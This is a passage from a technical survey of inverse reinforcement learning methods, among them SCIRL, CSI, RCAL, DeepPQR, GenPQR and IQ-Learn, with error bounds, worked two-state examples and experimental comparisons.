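0 ≤ E[V*(s) − V^E(s)] ≤ (C/(1−γ)) · (ε_Q + ε_c · 2γ‖r‖/(1−γ))

The average is over the states that the expert visits in the long run. The classification error ε_c is the share of those states in which the classifier picks the wrong action, and ‖r‖ is the largest absolute reward. Misestimating μ causes an error in θ·μ(s,a), and ε_Q is the gap between the largest and smallest values of that error across actions, averaged over states. An error that shifts all actions in a state equally therefore adds nothing to ε_Q. If ε_c and ε_Q are both zero, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

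The factor C measures how much more often other policies could visit a state than the expert does. It is at least 1, and it is infinite if another policy can reach a state that the expert never visits in the long run, as in the example, where the expert never returns to B. Even with C = 1, the bound is loose for long horizons. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the classifier is wrong in 1 per cent of states, this error alone adds 1.8 to the bound at γ = 0.9, where the values of two policies can differ by at most 20. At γ = 0.99, it adds 198, and the maximum difference is 200.

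The reward can also be useless when V* − V^E is small. For example, the difference is exactly zero under the constant reward from the heuristic. The heuristic gives no control over ε_Q, so the analysis does not cover it and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

### The highway experiment

Klein and colleagues tested SCIRL on a driving simulator. On a busy three-lane highway with random traffic, the car can move left or right, accelerate, brake or keep its speed, and it can drive off the road on either side. The expert optimised a handmade reward that favoured speed and penalised leaving the road and, more heavily, collisions. The learned reward had 729 features, one for each combination of nine horizontal positions of the car, 27 positions of the nearest other car and three speeds. The discount factor was 0.9.

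SCIRL received n demonstrations of n steps each, with n between 3 and 20, so it had between 9 and 400 transitions. It used the single-trajectory estimate and the heuristic. The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times and compared SCIRL with the same large-margin classifier without feature expectations, and with the projection algorithm, a version of Abbeel and Ng's nested method. The projection algorithm ran for 70 rounds and computed its policies and feature expectations exactly from the true transition probabilities. The score was the average value of the resulting policy under the expert's reward, with all states weighted equally, including those the expert rarely visited.

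With about 100 transitions, SCIRL matched the projection algorithm, and both came close to the expert. The plain classifier did worse with 400 transitions than SCIRL did with about ten. One run of SCIRL on 400 transitions took roughly a hundredth as long as the projection algorithm's 70 rounds. SCIRL's time covers only learning the reward, and getting a policy from it takes one more optimisation.

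The result shows that the heuristic can work when the expert's typical states are also the desirable ones, but the comparison with plain classification was lopsided. The classifier had a separate feature for every state-action pair, 3,645 in all, so nothing it learned in one state carried over to another. An optimiser turned SCIRL's reward into a policy, and in the thesis version of the experiment Klein gave that optimiser the true transition probabilities. Much of SCIRL's advantage in unvisited states may have come from planning with a known model.

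### When the reward is worth estimating

Plain classification has an error bound that looks at least as good as SCIRL's, but the two bounds measure losses under different rewards, so they do not settle which method gives the better policy. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, proved that a policy copied by a classifier loses at most 2C'‖r‖ε_c/(1−γ)² relative to the expert, where r is now the expert's true reward. The factor C' equals 1 if the training states follow the expert's long-run distribution. SCIRL's bound has nearly the same classification term, but its factor C may be much larger, and it adds an error from the feature expectations.

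Piot and colleagues therefore ran both methods on 100 randomly generated decision problems with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.99. Each dataset was one expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps, and they drew 100 datasets for each problem and trajectory length. They again used the true transition probabilities to optimise the learned rewards. The outcome depended on the expert's reward.

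| Expert's true reward | Same environment | Changed transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random value for every state and action | Plain classification better as data grew | Plain classification more robust |
| Nonzero for at most 2 per cent of state-action pairs | SCIRL better | SCIRL better, given enough data |
| Random value for every state, whatever the action | SCIRL better by more | SCIRL better, with less data |

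Their explanation is that when every action has its own reward, the best action depends little on later states, and a mistake does little harm because the next state offers similar rewards. When rewards are rare or attach only to states, one wrong action can lead the agent away from them.

For the last column, Piot and colleagues redrew the transition probabilities 50 times per problem without changing which states each action could reach. With the second and third kinds of reward, policies optimised for SCIRL's reward eventually did better in the changed environments than the expert's original policy. No method that only copies the policy could have done that, even with unlimited demonstrations. SCIRL's reward carried over to new conditions in these tests despite the heuristic, but the changes were modest.

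### Classification followed by regression

SCIRL requires a linear score and an estimate of the feature expectations. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, removed both requirements by bringing in the next states after the classification. Their method, CSI, first trains any score-based classifier on the expert's states and actions. It then treats the scores q as action values and computes a reward for every recorded transition:

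r̂ᵢ = q(sᵢ,aᵢ) − γ maxₐ q(sᵢ',a)

Finally, a regression predicts r̂ from the state and action. Each r̂ᵢ depends on which next state occurred, and the regression averages over these outcomes. With enough data, its prediction approaches q(s,a) − γ E[maxₐ' q(s',a')]. By construction, q satisfies the Bellman equation for this reward, so the classifier's policy is optimal for it.

The regression needs transitions for actions that the expert does not take, which can come from a second dataset. Without them, the regression could assign those actions a high reward. If only demonstrations are available, CSI therefore adds artificial examples that give every action the expert did not choose in a recorded state a reward of min r̂ − 1, one less than the lowest value computed from the demonstrations. This guarantees that the expert's actions have higher rewards than the alternatives in the training data,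 but the size of the penalty is arbitrary.

Suppose the expert goes to A and stays, and the classifier gives the expert's action a score of 1 and the other action a score of 0. The reward is then 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for staying in A and for switching in B. The other two actions get −0.5, whether the method computes this from real transitions or uses the artificial examples. This reward depends on whether the action matches the expert's, while SCIRL's reward of 1 in A and −1 in B depends only on the state. The two differ exactly by shaping with Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1. A classifier can add any Φ(s) to all its scores in a state without changing a prediction, so in CSI the classifier's design and regularisation determine which of the equivalent rewards results. In SCIRL, with true feature expectations, the assumption that the reward depends only on the state determines it.

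If the two actions in B swapped effects, so that staying led to A, an agent with SCIRL's reward would stay and reach A, while an agent with CSI's reward would keep switching and remain in B. The correct prediction depends on whether the expert cares about being in A or about the actions themselves.

CSI's bound is similar in form to SCIRL's:

0 ≤ E[V*(s) − V^E(s)] ≤ (1/(1−γ)) · (ε_c Δq + ε_r(1 + C*))

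Here Δq is the largest gap between the scores of two actions in the same state, and ε_r is the regression error. C* compares the expert's visits only with those of the optimal policy for the learned reward, so it is smaller than SCIRL's C, which covers the worst sequence of policies. Both errors are standard in supervised learning, and Klein considers them easier to control than the error in the feature expectations. The analysis again does not cover the artificial examples.

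Klein tested both methods on the highway and on the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car has to escape from a valley. Using only demonstrations, both outperformed plain classification and relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which also used transitions from a random policy. On the mountain car, CSI was clearly better than SCIRL with 10 transitions, but the differences at 30, 100 and 300 transitions were not significant at the 1 per cent level. On the highway, CSI was better by a small but significant margin from 49 transitions upwards.

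The expert's demonstrations were enough to learn a reward but not to train a new policy on it. On the mountain car task, Klein optimised the learned rewards with 1,000 random trajectories of five steps each, far more data than the expert provided.

### Penalising the implied reward during classification

CSI trains its classifier before it looks at any next state, so information about consequences cannot improve the scores. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, put the two steps into one objective. Their method, RCAL, minimises

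J(q) + (λ/M) Σⱼ |q(sⱼ,aⱼ) − γ maxₐ q(sⱼ',a)|

J(q) is the large-margin loss for the expert's actions, with a general score q(s,a) in place of θ·μ(s,a) and without the penalty on weights. The second term runs over M transitions, which may come from the expert alone or include other behaviour. Each absolute value is the size of the reward that the scores imply for one transition, and penalising it favours scores that fit the expert's actions with few nonzero rewards. Where the implied reward is zero, an action's score is γ times the best score in the next state, so a high score raises the scores of the earlier actions that lead to it.

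In a state from the demonstrations, RCAL's margin pushes the scores of unseen actions below the score of the expert's action, without assigning them made-up values. Any recorded non-expert transition also links its action to the state that followed. If neither dataset contains an action, its score depends on how the classifier generalises. RCAL outputs a policy that chooses the action with the highest score. The reward is a by-product and was not evaluated separately.

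When transitions are random, the penalty is larger than the size of the average implied reward. Suppose an action with a score of 1 leads with equal probability to states whose best scores are 0 and 4, and γ = 0.5. The implied rewards are 1 and −1, which average to zero, but the average penalty is 1. Piot and colleagues showed that the penalty never understates the size of the average implied reward in the limit of many transitions, so scores with a low penalty imply a sparse reward. But a sparse reward can also come with a high penalty, and the method may distort scores to avoid variation that comes only from chance.

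The objective is not convex, so training may stop at a local minimum. Piot and colleagues minimised it by boosting, which builds q as a weighted sum of small classification trees. Each new tree raises the score of the expert's action and lowers the score of the other action that ranks highest once the margin is added. It also adjusts the scores at both ends of each transition to shrink the implied reward. The trees replace features that the analyst would otherwise have to choose.

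On the highway, the researchers first gave every method only five expert trajectories. This time the optimiser for SCIRL's reward had to learn from the same data, and it failed to converge. RCAL needed no separate optimisation and did better than boosted classification without the penalty. After the researchers added 100 random trajectories of ten steps each, the optimiser worked, and SCIRL and RCAL performed about equally well. RCAL reached its best performance with fewer demonstrations and used 30 trees, while SCIRL's setup had 3,645 features.

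They also ran 100 randomly generated problems with up to 100,000 states, in which nearby states tended to follow the same action. RCAL had the best average performance. Its lead over boosted classification was slight with expert data alone but became large when the random trajectories were added. The problems suited RCAL because its penalty is designed for rewards that are zero in most states, and only a tenth of the states had a nonzero reward. SCIRL did poorly because its optimiser failed or its features were unsuitable, so its results are poor evidence about the quality of its rewards.

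### Limits that later methods removed

CSI and RCAL removed the need for linear rewards and chosen features, but their scores have no natural scale. A large-margin classifier is trained to score the expert's action above the others by 1, whether the expert prefers it slightly or strongly. Later methods instead estimate the probability of each action, which shows how strong the preference is if the expert follows a softmax policy. IQ-Learn, like RCAL, trains a single action-value function on transitions, but it does not assume a sparse reward.

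The problem of unseen actions is harder to remove. If nobody took an action in a state, the data do not show where it leads or how the expert would have continued. A method can make up for the missing information with wider data, generalisation from similar states or an assumption about the reward. SCIRL's constant reward in the two-state world shows that a classifier can reach perfect accuracy on the demonstrations even when the assumption used in place of the missing information is wrong.

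## Estimating the policy by classification and the reward by regression

A classifier that outputs probabilities gives the differences between action values in each state, as in the two-state example. Economists used this fact to build an estimator in 1993. Later machine learning methods that followed it recover a reward by classifying the expert's actions and then running regressions on the recorded next states.

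### From choice probabilities to values

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, wanted to avoid solving the agent's whole decision problem again at every trial value of the parameters. They argued that this cost had kept economists from estimating any but the simplest models and from trying alternative specifications. They proved that the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences between the action values there, for a wide class of distributions of the agent's private shocks. With Gumbel shocks the relation is simple. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), subtracting the same expression for another action b removes V:

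log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

The level of Q in each state is still unknown, and Hotz and Miller found it using an action that ends the decision problem. In their application, married couples decide in each period whether to be sterilised. Sterilisation is irreversible, so its value is the discounted utility of the children the couple already has. The value of reaching state s' while still fertile is then V(s') = Q(s',sterilise) − log π(sterilise|s'). If couples in state s' rarely choose sterilisation, the second term is large, so remaining fertile must have a high value for them. The calculation needs choice probabilities only one period ahead. Hotz and Miller applied it to data from the 1975 National Fertility Survey, in a model with too many states for the usual maximum-likelihood approach.

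Few problems have such an action, but an anchor action with a known reward g(s) in every state is enough. Kang derives the missing level by writing the anchor's action value in two ways. By the softmax formula, it equals V(s) plus the log of the anchor's probability. By the soft Bellman equation, it equals g(s) + γ E[V(s')]. Setting the two equal gives

V(s) = g(s) − log π(anchor|s) + γ E[V(s') | s, anchor]

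This equation has the form of the value equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives g(s) − log π(anchor|s) at each step, and it contains no maximum or log of summed exponentials. In the two-state example with staying as the anchor, V(A) = 1.609 + 0.5 V(A), so V(A) = 3.219, as before.

Hotz and Miller still described preferences by a formula with a few parameters, and chose the parameters so that predicted choices matched observed ones. Their method, the fast one that Sanghvi and colleagues timed, evaluates each trial reward under the expert's estimated policy. A later refinement, the nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm, replaces the original policy estimate with the policy implied by the fitted reward, then fits again. Repeating these steps converges to the nested fixed-point algorithm's answer if the first policy estimate is close enough to the truth.

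### DeepPQR

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) replaced the parametric formula with neural networks. It estimates the policy, then Q, then the reward.

1. Estimate π(a|s) from the demonstrations. Geng and colleagues used the policy from an adversarial method and discarded its reward, but any estimator of action probabilities will do.
2. Take the transitions in which the expert chose the anchor. Regress g(s) + γ[Q(s',anchor) − log π(anchor|s')] on s to estimate Q(s,anchor), and repeat with the new estimate on the right-hand side until it settles. For every other action, add log π(a|s) − log π(anchor|s).
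3. Using all transitions, regress Q(s',anchor) − log π(anchor|s') on s and a. The prediction estimates E[V(s')], and the reward is Q minus γ times this prediction.

The regressions average over the random next states, so the method doesn't need transition probabilities. In the two-state example, step 2 gives 1.609 and 0.693 for staying in A and B. Adding the log-odds gives 2.996 and 0.693 for switching. Step 3 then returns the true rewards.

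Geng and colleagues proved that the method recovers the reward exactly when the policy and the transition probabilities are known and the anchor's reward is correct. For unknown transitions, they bounded the average error. An error of at most ε in log π adds at most 2ε/(1−γ) to the bound. However, ε must bound the error at every state and action, and training a classifier on average likelihood does not limit its largest error. The regression error in step 2 grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), while the usual bound for learning an optimal policy this way grows with 1/(1−γ)². The regression evaluates only the anchor action, so it never has to search for the best action.

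In simulations with a nonlinear reward, DeepPQR estimated the reward more accurately than the other methods tested, including a method from economics that is restricted to linear rewards. Its Q estimates were poor early in training because each one adds up the outputs of three networks. Geng and colleagues warn that the results may be less accurate when the reward assumed for the anchor action is wrong.

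They then applied the method to 11 airlines deciding which of 1,770 city pairs to serve. Staying out of a market earns nothing there, which makes it a natural anchor. The five most rewarding markets for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub, and the learned reward predicted entry decisions better than the linear method did. When the researchers raised the number of non-stop competitors in each market from 5 to 9, most airlines became less likely to enter, but American Airlines became more likely to. Geng and colleagues think this odd result comes from unrecorded factors that affect both competition and profit. For example, a busy market may attract both American Airlines and its competitors. The method would then attribute the market's appeal to the competitors, an error that using an anchor does not correct.

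### GenPQR

Some problems have no action with a known reward, and in others the expert rarely takes it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* therefore generalises DeepPQR to a method called GenPQR, which requires only a known weighted average of the rewards in each state:

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

The weights μ(a|s) form a reference policy, which no one needs to have followed. If there is an anchor action, μ always takes it. For any function f(s,a), let μf(s) be its average over actions, weighted by μ(a|s).

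1. Fit a classifier to the expert's actions and take log π(a|s).
2. Estimate Q^μ, the action value of the reference policy μ when the reward is log π(a|s) − g(s).
3. Return r(s,a) = Q^μ(s,a) − μQ^μ(s) + g(s).

Fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method in offline reinforcement learning, can carry out step 2. It starts with Q^μ = 0 and computes a target for each recorded transition:

log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ μQ^μ(s')

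A regression then predicts the targets from s and a. Its predictions become the new Q^μ, and the cycle repeats. The actions in the data come from the expert, but each target uses the actions that μ would take in the next state. With continuous actions, a conditional density replaces the classifier's probabilities, and random draws from μ can approximate the average.

### Why the algorithm works

As explained earlier, every reward that fits the expert's policy has the form

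r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')]

where V is the state value that belongs to that reward. The classifier supplies log π, so only V is missing. Averaging both sides over actions with the weights μ turns the left-hand side into g(s), and rearranging gives

V(s) = g(s) − μ log π(s) + γ E_μ[V(s')]

where E_μ averages over the actions of μ as well as the next states. This equation is linear, because each unknown value is only multiplied by a fixed weight and added to the others. The classifier has already measured the outcome of the one nonlinear step in the soft Bellman equation, the log of summed exponentials. With a finite number of states, solving one system of linear equations gives V. Since γ is below 1, there is exactly one bounded solution.

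The function Q^μ packages the same calculation in a form that regression can handle. By definition,

Q^μ(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ E[μQ^μ(s')]

Averaging this over the actions of μ gives the equation for V with all signs reversed, so μQ^μ = −V. Substituting into the formula for the reward gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) − μQ^μ(s) + γ E[μQ^μ(s')]

The last term is Q^μ(s,a) − log π(a|s) + g(s), by the definition of Q^μ. The two log π terms cancel and leave Q^μ − μQ^μ + g. Q^μ already includes the average over next states, so GenPQR does not need DeepPQR's final regression.

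The two-state example can be solved by hand. Staying is the anchor, so g = 0 and μ always stays. The value of staying in A satisfies Q^μ = −1.609 + 0.5 Q^μ, so Q^μ = −3.219. The same calculation for staying in B gives −1.386. Switching in A leads to B, so its value is −0.223 + 0.5 × (−1.386) = −0.916. Switching in B leads to A, so its value is −0.693 + 0.5 × (−3.219) = −2.303.

| State | Action | log π | Q^μ | μQ^μ | Reward |
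|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | −1.609 | −3.219 | −3.219 | 0 |
| A | switch | −0.223 | −0.916 | −3.219 | 2.303 |
| B | stay | −0.693 | −1.386 | −1.386 | 0 |
| B | switch | −0.693 | −2.303 | −1.386 | −0.916 |

If fitted Q-evaluation stops after one round in this example, the estimated rewards for switching are the log-odds, 1.386 in A and 0 in B. These would be correct for an expert who ignored the future. The estimates are 1.844 and −0.458 after two rounds, and 2.073 and −0.687 after three. Each further round halves the remaining error.

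An analyst can try another normalisation by keeping the classifier and repeating only the later steps. Suppose we don't know that staying earns nothing, but we know from a second dataset that the expert's average reward is 1.842 in A and −0.458 in B. Setting μ = π and using these averages for g gives the same four rewards.

However, the analyst must divide the averages by the expert's temperature before entering them. An expert with a temperature of 2 and doubled rewards behaves identically, but its average rewards are 3.684 and −0.916. If the analyst enters these without dividing by 2, staying in A gets a reward of 1.04 instead of 0. A zero-reward anchor avoids this problem because zero divided by any temperature is still zero.

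### What the error depends on

GenPQR's error bound treats the policy estimate and the regressions separately. In simplified form, ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

error ≤ (√(C_a C)/(1−γ)) · (ε + √(d_Q/n) + √(d_π/(p n)))

The error on the left is the root mean square error of the reward, weighted by how often the expert visits each state and takes each action. The number of transitions is n.

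**Coverage.** C_a is the largest value of μ(a|s)/π(a|s). In the two-state example with staying as the anchor, C_a is 1/0.2 = 5, because the expert stays in A a fifth of the time. C multiplies C_a by two similar ratios for states, which are large when the reference policy and the data lead to different states in the long run. If μ is the expert's own policy and the data follow its long-run behaviour, both C_a and C equal 1. A reference policy close to the expert's therefore gives a better bound, but only if the analyst knows the average reward under it.

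**Horizon.** The factor 1/(1−γ) arises because an error in log π at one state affects the estimated value of every earlier state that leads there. Before simplification, the bound multiplies the policy error by √C_a · (1 + γ√C/(1−γ)). If both constants are 1, this multiplier is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.9. If both are 5, as they can be in the two-state example, it is 7 at γ = 0.5 and would be 47 at γ = 0.9.

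**Regression error.** The term ε is the worst-case error in fitting the targets that the regression's own predictions generate, even with unlimited data. The other regression term depends on d_Q, the complexity of the class of functions the regression chooses from. The full bound also includes the error from stopping after K rounds, which shrinks with γ^K. Any error in Q^μ that is the same for all actions in a state cancels when step 3 subtracts the average.

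**Rare actions.** The last term depends on d_π, the complexity of the classifier, and on p, the smallest probability of any action under the expert or the estimate. A nearly deterministic expert makes p small. Suppose an expert visits a state 1,000 times. An action with probability 0.5 occurs about 500 times, and its estimated log-probability has a standard error of about 0.03. An action with probability 0.01 occurs about ten times, and the standard error is about 0.3. If an action never occurs, its estimated log-probability is minus infinity. Practitioners therefore set a minimum probability, but a minimum of 0.01 overstates the log-probability of an action with true probability 0.001 by 2.3.

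The error measure gives little weight to actions the expert seldom takes, so their estimated rewards can be badly wrong even when the bound is small. If the environment changes, the expert may choose those actions.

Compared with the DeepPQR analysis, this bound allows any type of regression and uses an average error in log π, which training the classifier helps to control.

### Tests against DeepPQR

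*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares the two methods in a simulated environment adapted from the one used for DeepPQR. States have five continuous dimensions, γ is 0.9, demonstrations come in trajectories of ten steps, and the anchor's true reward is zero. The first test has five actions, and both methods use the same policy estimate. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

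| Trajectories | Anchor transitions | Reward MSE, DeepPQR | Reward MSE, GenPQR | Correlation, DeepPQR | Correlation, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 (16%) | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 (16%) | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 (25%) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR's advantage was large when there were few anchor transitions and small when there were many. GenPQR also took about 30 per cent less time because it skips a regression.

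GenPQR is more accurate than DeepPQR because it fits one network to all the actions, so transitions for other actions help shape its predictions for the anchor action. If Q^μ had a separate table entry for every state and action, GenPQR would lose this advantage, because both methods would estimate the anchor's entries from the same anchor transitions. Sharing a network helps here because the actions have related effects, with each shifting the state by its own fixed amount. It would help less if the anchor worked quite differently from the other actions.

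A second test held the number of trajectories at 2,500 and raised the number of actions from 5 to 40, which cut the anchor transitions from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4 at 40 actions, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 whether its policy came from behaviour cloning or the adversarial method.

The choice of classifier also affects the error. With 1,000 trajectories and a more common anchor, GenPQR had an error of 0.37 with a policy from behaviour cloning and 0.63 with the adversarial policy, which also predicted held-out actions less well. DeepPQR had an error of 0.79 with the adversarial policy. Replacing the neural regression with boosted trees raised GenPQR's error to 1.07, but the trees ran for only four rounds of fitted Q-evaluation, while the network ran for eight. At γ = 0.9, γ^K is still 0.66 after K = 4 rounds and 0.43 after K = 8, so early stopping may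 account for some of the error in both versions.

The third test had 20 actions and added outcome data. One dataset contained 2,500 trajectories of states and actions without rewards, and another contained states and noisy rewards without actions. This approach needs both datasets to recover the rewards. Together they provide the expert's policy and its average reward in each state, so GenPQR can use μ = π.

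| Method | Outcome trajectories | Reward MSE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPQR, anchor | none | 2.253 |
| GenPQR, anchor | none | 0.443 |
| GenPQR, outcome data | 100 | 0.452 |
| GenPQR, outcome data | 250 | 0.319 |
| GenPQR, outcome data | 1,000 | 0.234 |
| GenPQR, outcome data | 5,000 | 0.210 |
| GenPQR, true policy and average rewards | not needed | 0.097 |

With 100 outcome trajectories, the extra data were no better than the anchor. With 5,000, they cut the error by 53 per cent and gave a better result in all 100 runs. Most of the improvement came from the first 1,000 trajectories. The last row shows that just over half of the remaining error came from estimating the policy and the average rewards. Forcing DeepPQR to give the anchor exactly zero reward reduced its error by only 3.5 per cent, so its failure to do so explains little of its poor result.

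These simulations favour both methods, because the expert follows the softmax model exactly and the assumed normalisation holds. The outcome study also assumes that the recorded outcome is the expert's reward plus noise. In medicine, a patient's measured health may be only part of what a physician cares about, and GenPQR would then attribute the rest to the wrong actions or states.

### Confidence intervals

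A health economist cannot use an error bound with unknown constants to judge how precise a particular estimate is. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows how to compute confidence intervals while still using flexible machine learning for the policy and the values. The intervals apply to summaries of the reward that vary smoothly with log π and the transition probabilities, such as the average value of a policy, but not to the reward at a single point in a continuous state space.

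The obvious estimate fits the classifier and the value function and computes the summary from them. But flexible learners accept some bias in return for less variance. That bias can shrink more slowly than 1/√n, the rate at which ordinary sampling error shrinks, and an interval around the estimate may then miss the truth far more often than it should. van der Laan and colleagues remove most of the bias by adding the average over the data of

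α(s,a) − Σ_b π̂(b|s) α(s,b) + β(s,a,s')

Here π̂ is the estimated policy, and α(s,a) measures how sensitive the summary is to log π for that state and action. If π̂ is correct, the first two terms average to zero, because the expert's actions then occur as often as predicted. If the expert takes some action more often than π̂ predicts, the average of these two terms estimates how much this distorts the summary. The function β estimates the distortion from errors about transitions. Existing formulas for β from problems with observed rewards apply unchanged.

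After the correction, the remaining error consists of squares and products of the estimation errors. If each estimation error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), these terms become negligible compared with sampling error. The estimate is then approximately normal, and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side covers the target about 95 per cent of the time in large samples. Its variance is also the smallest that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in this model.

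Some useful targets need no normalisation. The log-policy reward is sufficient for the difference in value between two policies in the same environment, and for the effect of removing an option, such as when a hospital withdraws a treatment. If switching in A becomes impossible in the two-state example, the expert's probability of staying in B rises from 0.5 to 0.77 under both the true reward and the log-policy reward. The shaping terms still cancel because removing an action, unlike changing the transition probabilities, does not alter the effects of the other actions. The method gives an interval for the change in the expert's value.

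Other targets depend on the normalisation, such as the value of a policy under the normalised reward or a coefficient in a linear approximation to that reward. The engine replacement cost in Rust's bus study is one such coefficient.

The intervals measure only sampling error. They assume a softmax expert, a correct discount factor and action probabilities that stay above some minimum. If the discount factor is wrong, more demonstrations narrow the intervals around the wrong reward.

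### How quickly the error can shrink

The terms √(d_Q/n) and √(d_π/n) apply to functions of fixed complexity. When the form of the expert's policy is unknown, the complexity has to grow with the data, and learning is slower. Belomestny and colleagues derived rates in this case for the reward that their least-squares criterion selects. They fit the policy by maximum likelihood with a penalty for complexity, then find the shaping term closest to log π and subtract it from log π.

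The data form one long trajectory, in which successive states are correlated. If the process becomes nearly independent of its starting state after about τ steps, N steps provide roughly as much information as N/τ independent observations. Suppose the expert's action values have about β derivatives and depend on d state variables. With suitable neural networks, the mean squared error of the reward estimate then shrinks at the rate N^(−2β/(2β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors.

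The rate worsens quickly as the number of state variables grows. With two derivatives, halving the root mean square error takes about 6 times as much data for one state variable, 23 times for five and 4,096 times for twenty. Belomestny and colleagues also proved that no estimator can have a better exponent in the worst case, even when the shaping term is known. The difficulty lies in estimating the expert's policy, so a better second stage could not remove it. Faster learning requires more structure, such as a policy that depends on only a few of the recorded variables.

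Unlike GenPQR's bound, the basic result has no factor of 1/(1−γ), because subtracting the closest shaping term is an orthogonal projection, which never enlarges an error. Anchor normalisation does not have this guarantee. The result assumes that the analyst can compute the projection exactly, which requires the transition probabilities and the expert's long-run distribution of states.

When the transitions are unknown, Belomestny and colleagues approximate the effect of each action with a finite set of basis functions and update the coefficients along the recorded trajectory. The coefficients that track averages over next states change quickly, while those used to find the shaping term change slowly. The error from this approximation is multiplied by 2γ/(1−γ), which is 18 at γ = 0.9, so a long horizon again makes the reward harder to estimate.

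## Fitting an action-value function and deriving the reward from it

GenPQR trains a classifier first and estimates values afterwards. Other methods train a single function, Q, and obtain both the policy and the reward from it. Fitting the softmax of Q to the expert's choices trains a classifier, and the rearranged soft Bellman equation gives the reward:

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')]

Rewards and Q functions correspond one to one, so an algorithm can search over Q instead of rewards, without an inner loop. The expert's choices leave one number per state undetermined, and the accuracy of the reward depends largely on how a method sets it.

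### What IQ-Learn maximises

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, started from the adversarial form of the problem, which alternates between changing the reward to favour the expert over a learner and improving the learner under that reward. They showed that the learner's best response to any Q is the softmax of Q. Substituting this response leaves a single function of Q to maximise. With a squared penalty on rewards, it is

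J(Q) = E_expert[r_Q(s,a)] − (1−γ) E[V(s₀)] − ¼ E_expert[r_Q(s,a)²]

Here s₀ is the starting state, and E_expert averages over the expert's occupancy, the discounted frequency with which the expert takes each action in each state. J is concave in Q, so when Q is a table, every local maximum of J is a global maximum. This guarantee is lost when Q is a neural network, because J is not concave in the network's weights.

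The first term is the expert's average reward under r_Q. On its own, it would grow without limit if all rewards rose together. The second term prevents this by subtracting the most that any policy could collect under the same reward, including the entropy bonus. The third term penalises large rewards.

The first two terms turn out to be familiar. For any policy, the average of V(s) − γV(s') over its occupancy equals (1−γ)E[V(s₀)], because successive terms cancel along each trajectory, as they do in shaping. Kang applies this to the expert's own occupancy:

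E_expert[Q(s,a) − γV(s')] − E_expert[V(s) − γV(s')] = E_expert[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = E_expert[log π(a|s)]

where π is the softmax of Q. The result is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which behaviour cloning also maximises, and the next states have dropped out. Shaping leaves the likelihood unchanged, so only the penalty can choose among the rewards that fit the expert's policy.

In the offline version, the cancellation is exact for every recorded transition. Garg and colleagues found that estimating V only at starting states led to overfitting, so they average V(s) − γV(s') over the demonstrations. Their online version averages the same difference over a mixture of expert and learner transitions, which requires interaction with the environment. In principle both averages estimate the same quantity, so interaction may stabilise training but does not determine which of the equivalent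 rewards is the expert's.

With continuous actions, V is an integral that has no simple formula, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy network to approximate the softmax of Q. They alternate between updating the two networks.

### The reward that the penalty selects

The two-state world shows the penalty's effect. Suppose the data follow the expert's long-run behaviour, in which the expert is in state A 5/13 of the time. The last column gives the reward with the smallest average square among all rewards that fit the expert's policy exactly.

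| State | Action | Share of data | True reward | Reward selected by the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1/13 | 0 | −1.07 |
| A | switch | 4/13 | 2.30 | 0.19 |
| B | stay | 4/13 | 0 | −0.02 |
| B | switch | 4/13 | −0.92 | 0.11 |

Both rewards produce the same policy, but in B, switching has a lower true reward than staying and a slightly higher selected reward. If switching in B stopped leading to A, the selected reward would give a probability of 0.47 that the expert stays, while the correct probability is 0.71.

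These figures hold in the limit of a very weak penalty. At the weight of ¼ in J(Q), the penalty also pulls the policy away from the data, so even with unlimited demonstrations the learned probability of switching in A is 0.73 instead of 0.8. A weaker penalty reduces this distortion, but it brings the reward closer to the last column of the table, not to the true reward.

Garg and colleagues also consider penalties that keep rewards within a range or make them vary smoothly. A range may not determine a unique reward. In this example, the true reward, the log-policy reward and the reward in the last column all lie between −2.5 and 2.5 and have the same likelihood.

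In 2021, Garg and colleagues reported that IQ-Learn's rewards had a high positive correlation with the true rewards on standard benchmarks, and presented this as evidence that the method could be used for inverse reinforcement learning. But shaping affects correlation, and in the table above the correlation is only 0.25 when all four state-action pairs count equally. Later tests were less favourable. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, IQ-Learn's average correlation over six simulated tasks was 0.53. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, tested it on a simulated version of Rust's bus problem. Its average error was between 112 and 119 per cent of the true reward, and did not improve as the data grew from 50 to 5,000 trajectories.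 Missing information about the level of Q would produce this pattern, because more demonstrations cannot supply it.

Kang and colleagues attribute the poor result to IQ-Learn's failure to ensure that Q satisfies the Bellman equation. But any Q satisfies that equation for the reward derived from it. IQ-Learn lacks a condition that ties Q to the expert's actual reward, such as the known reward of an anchor action.

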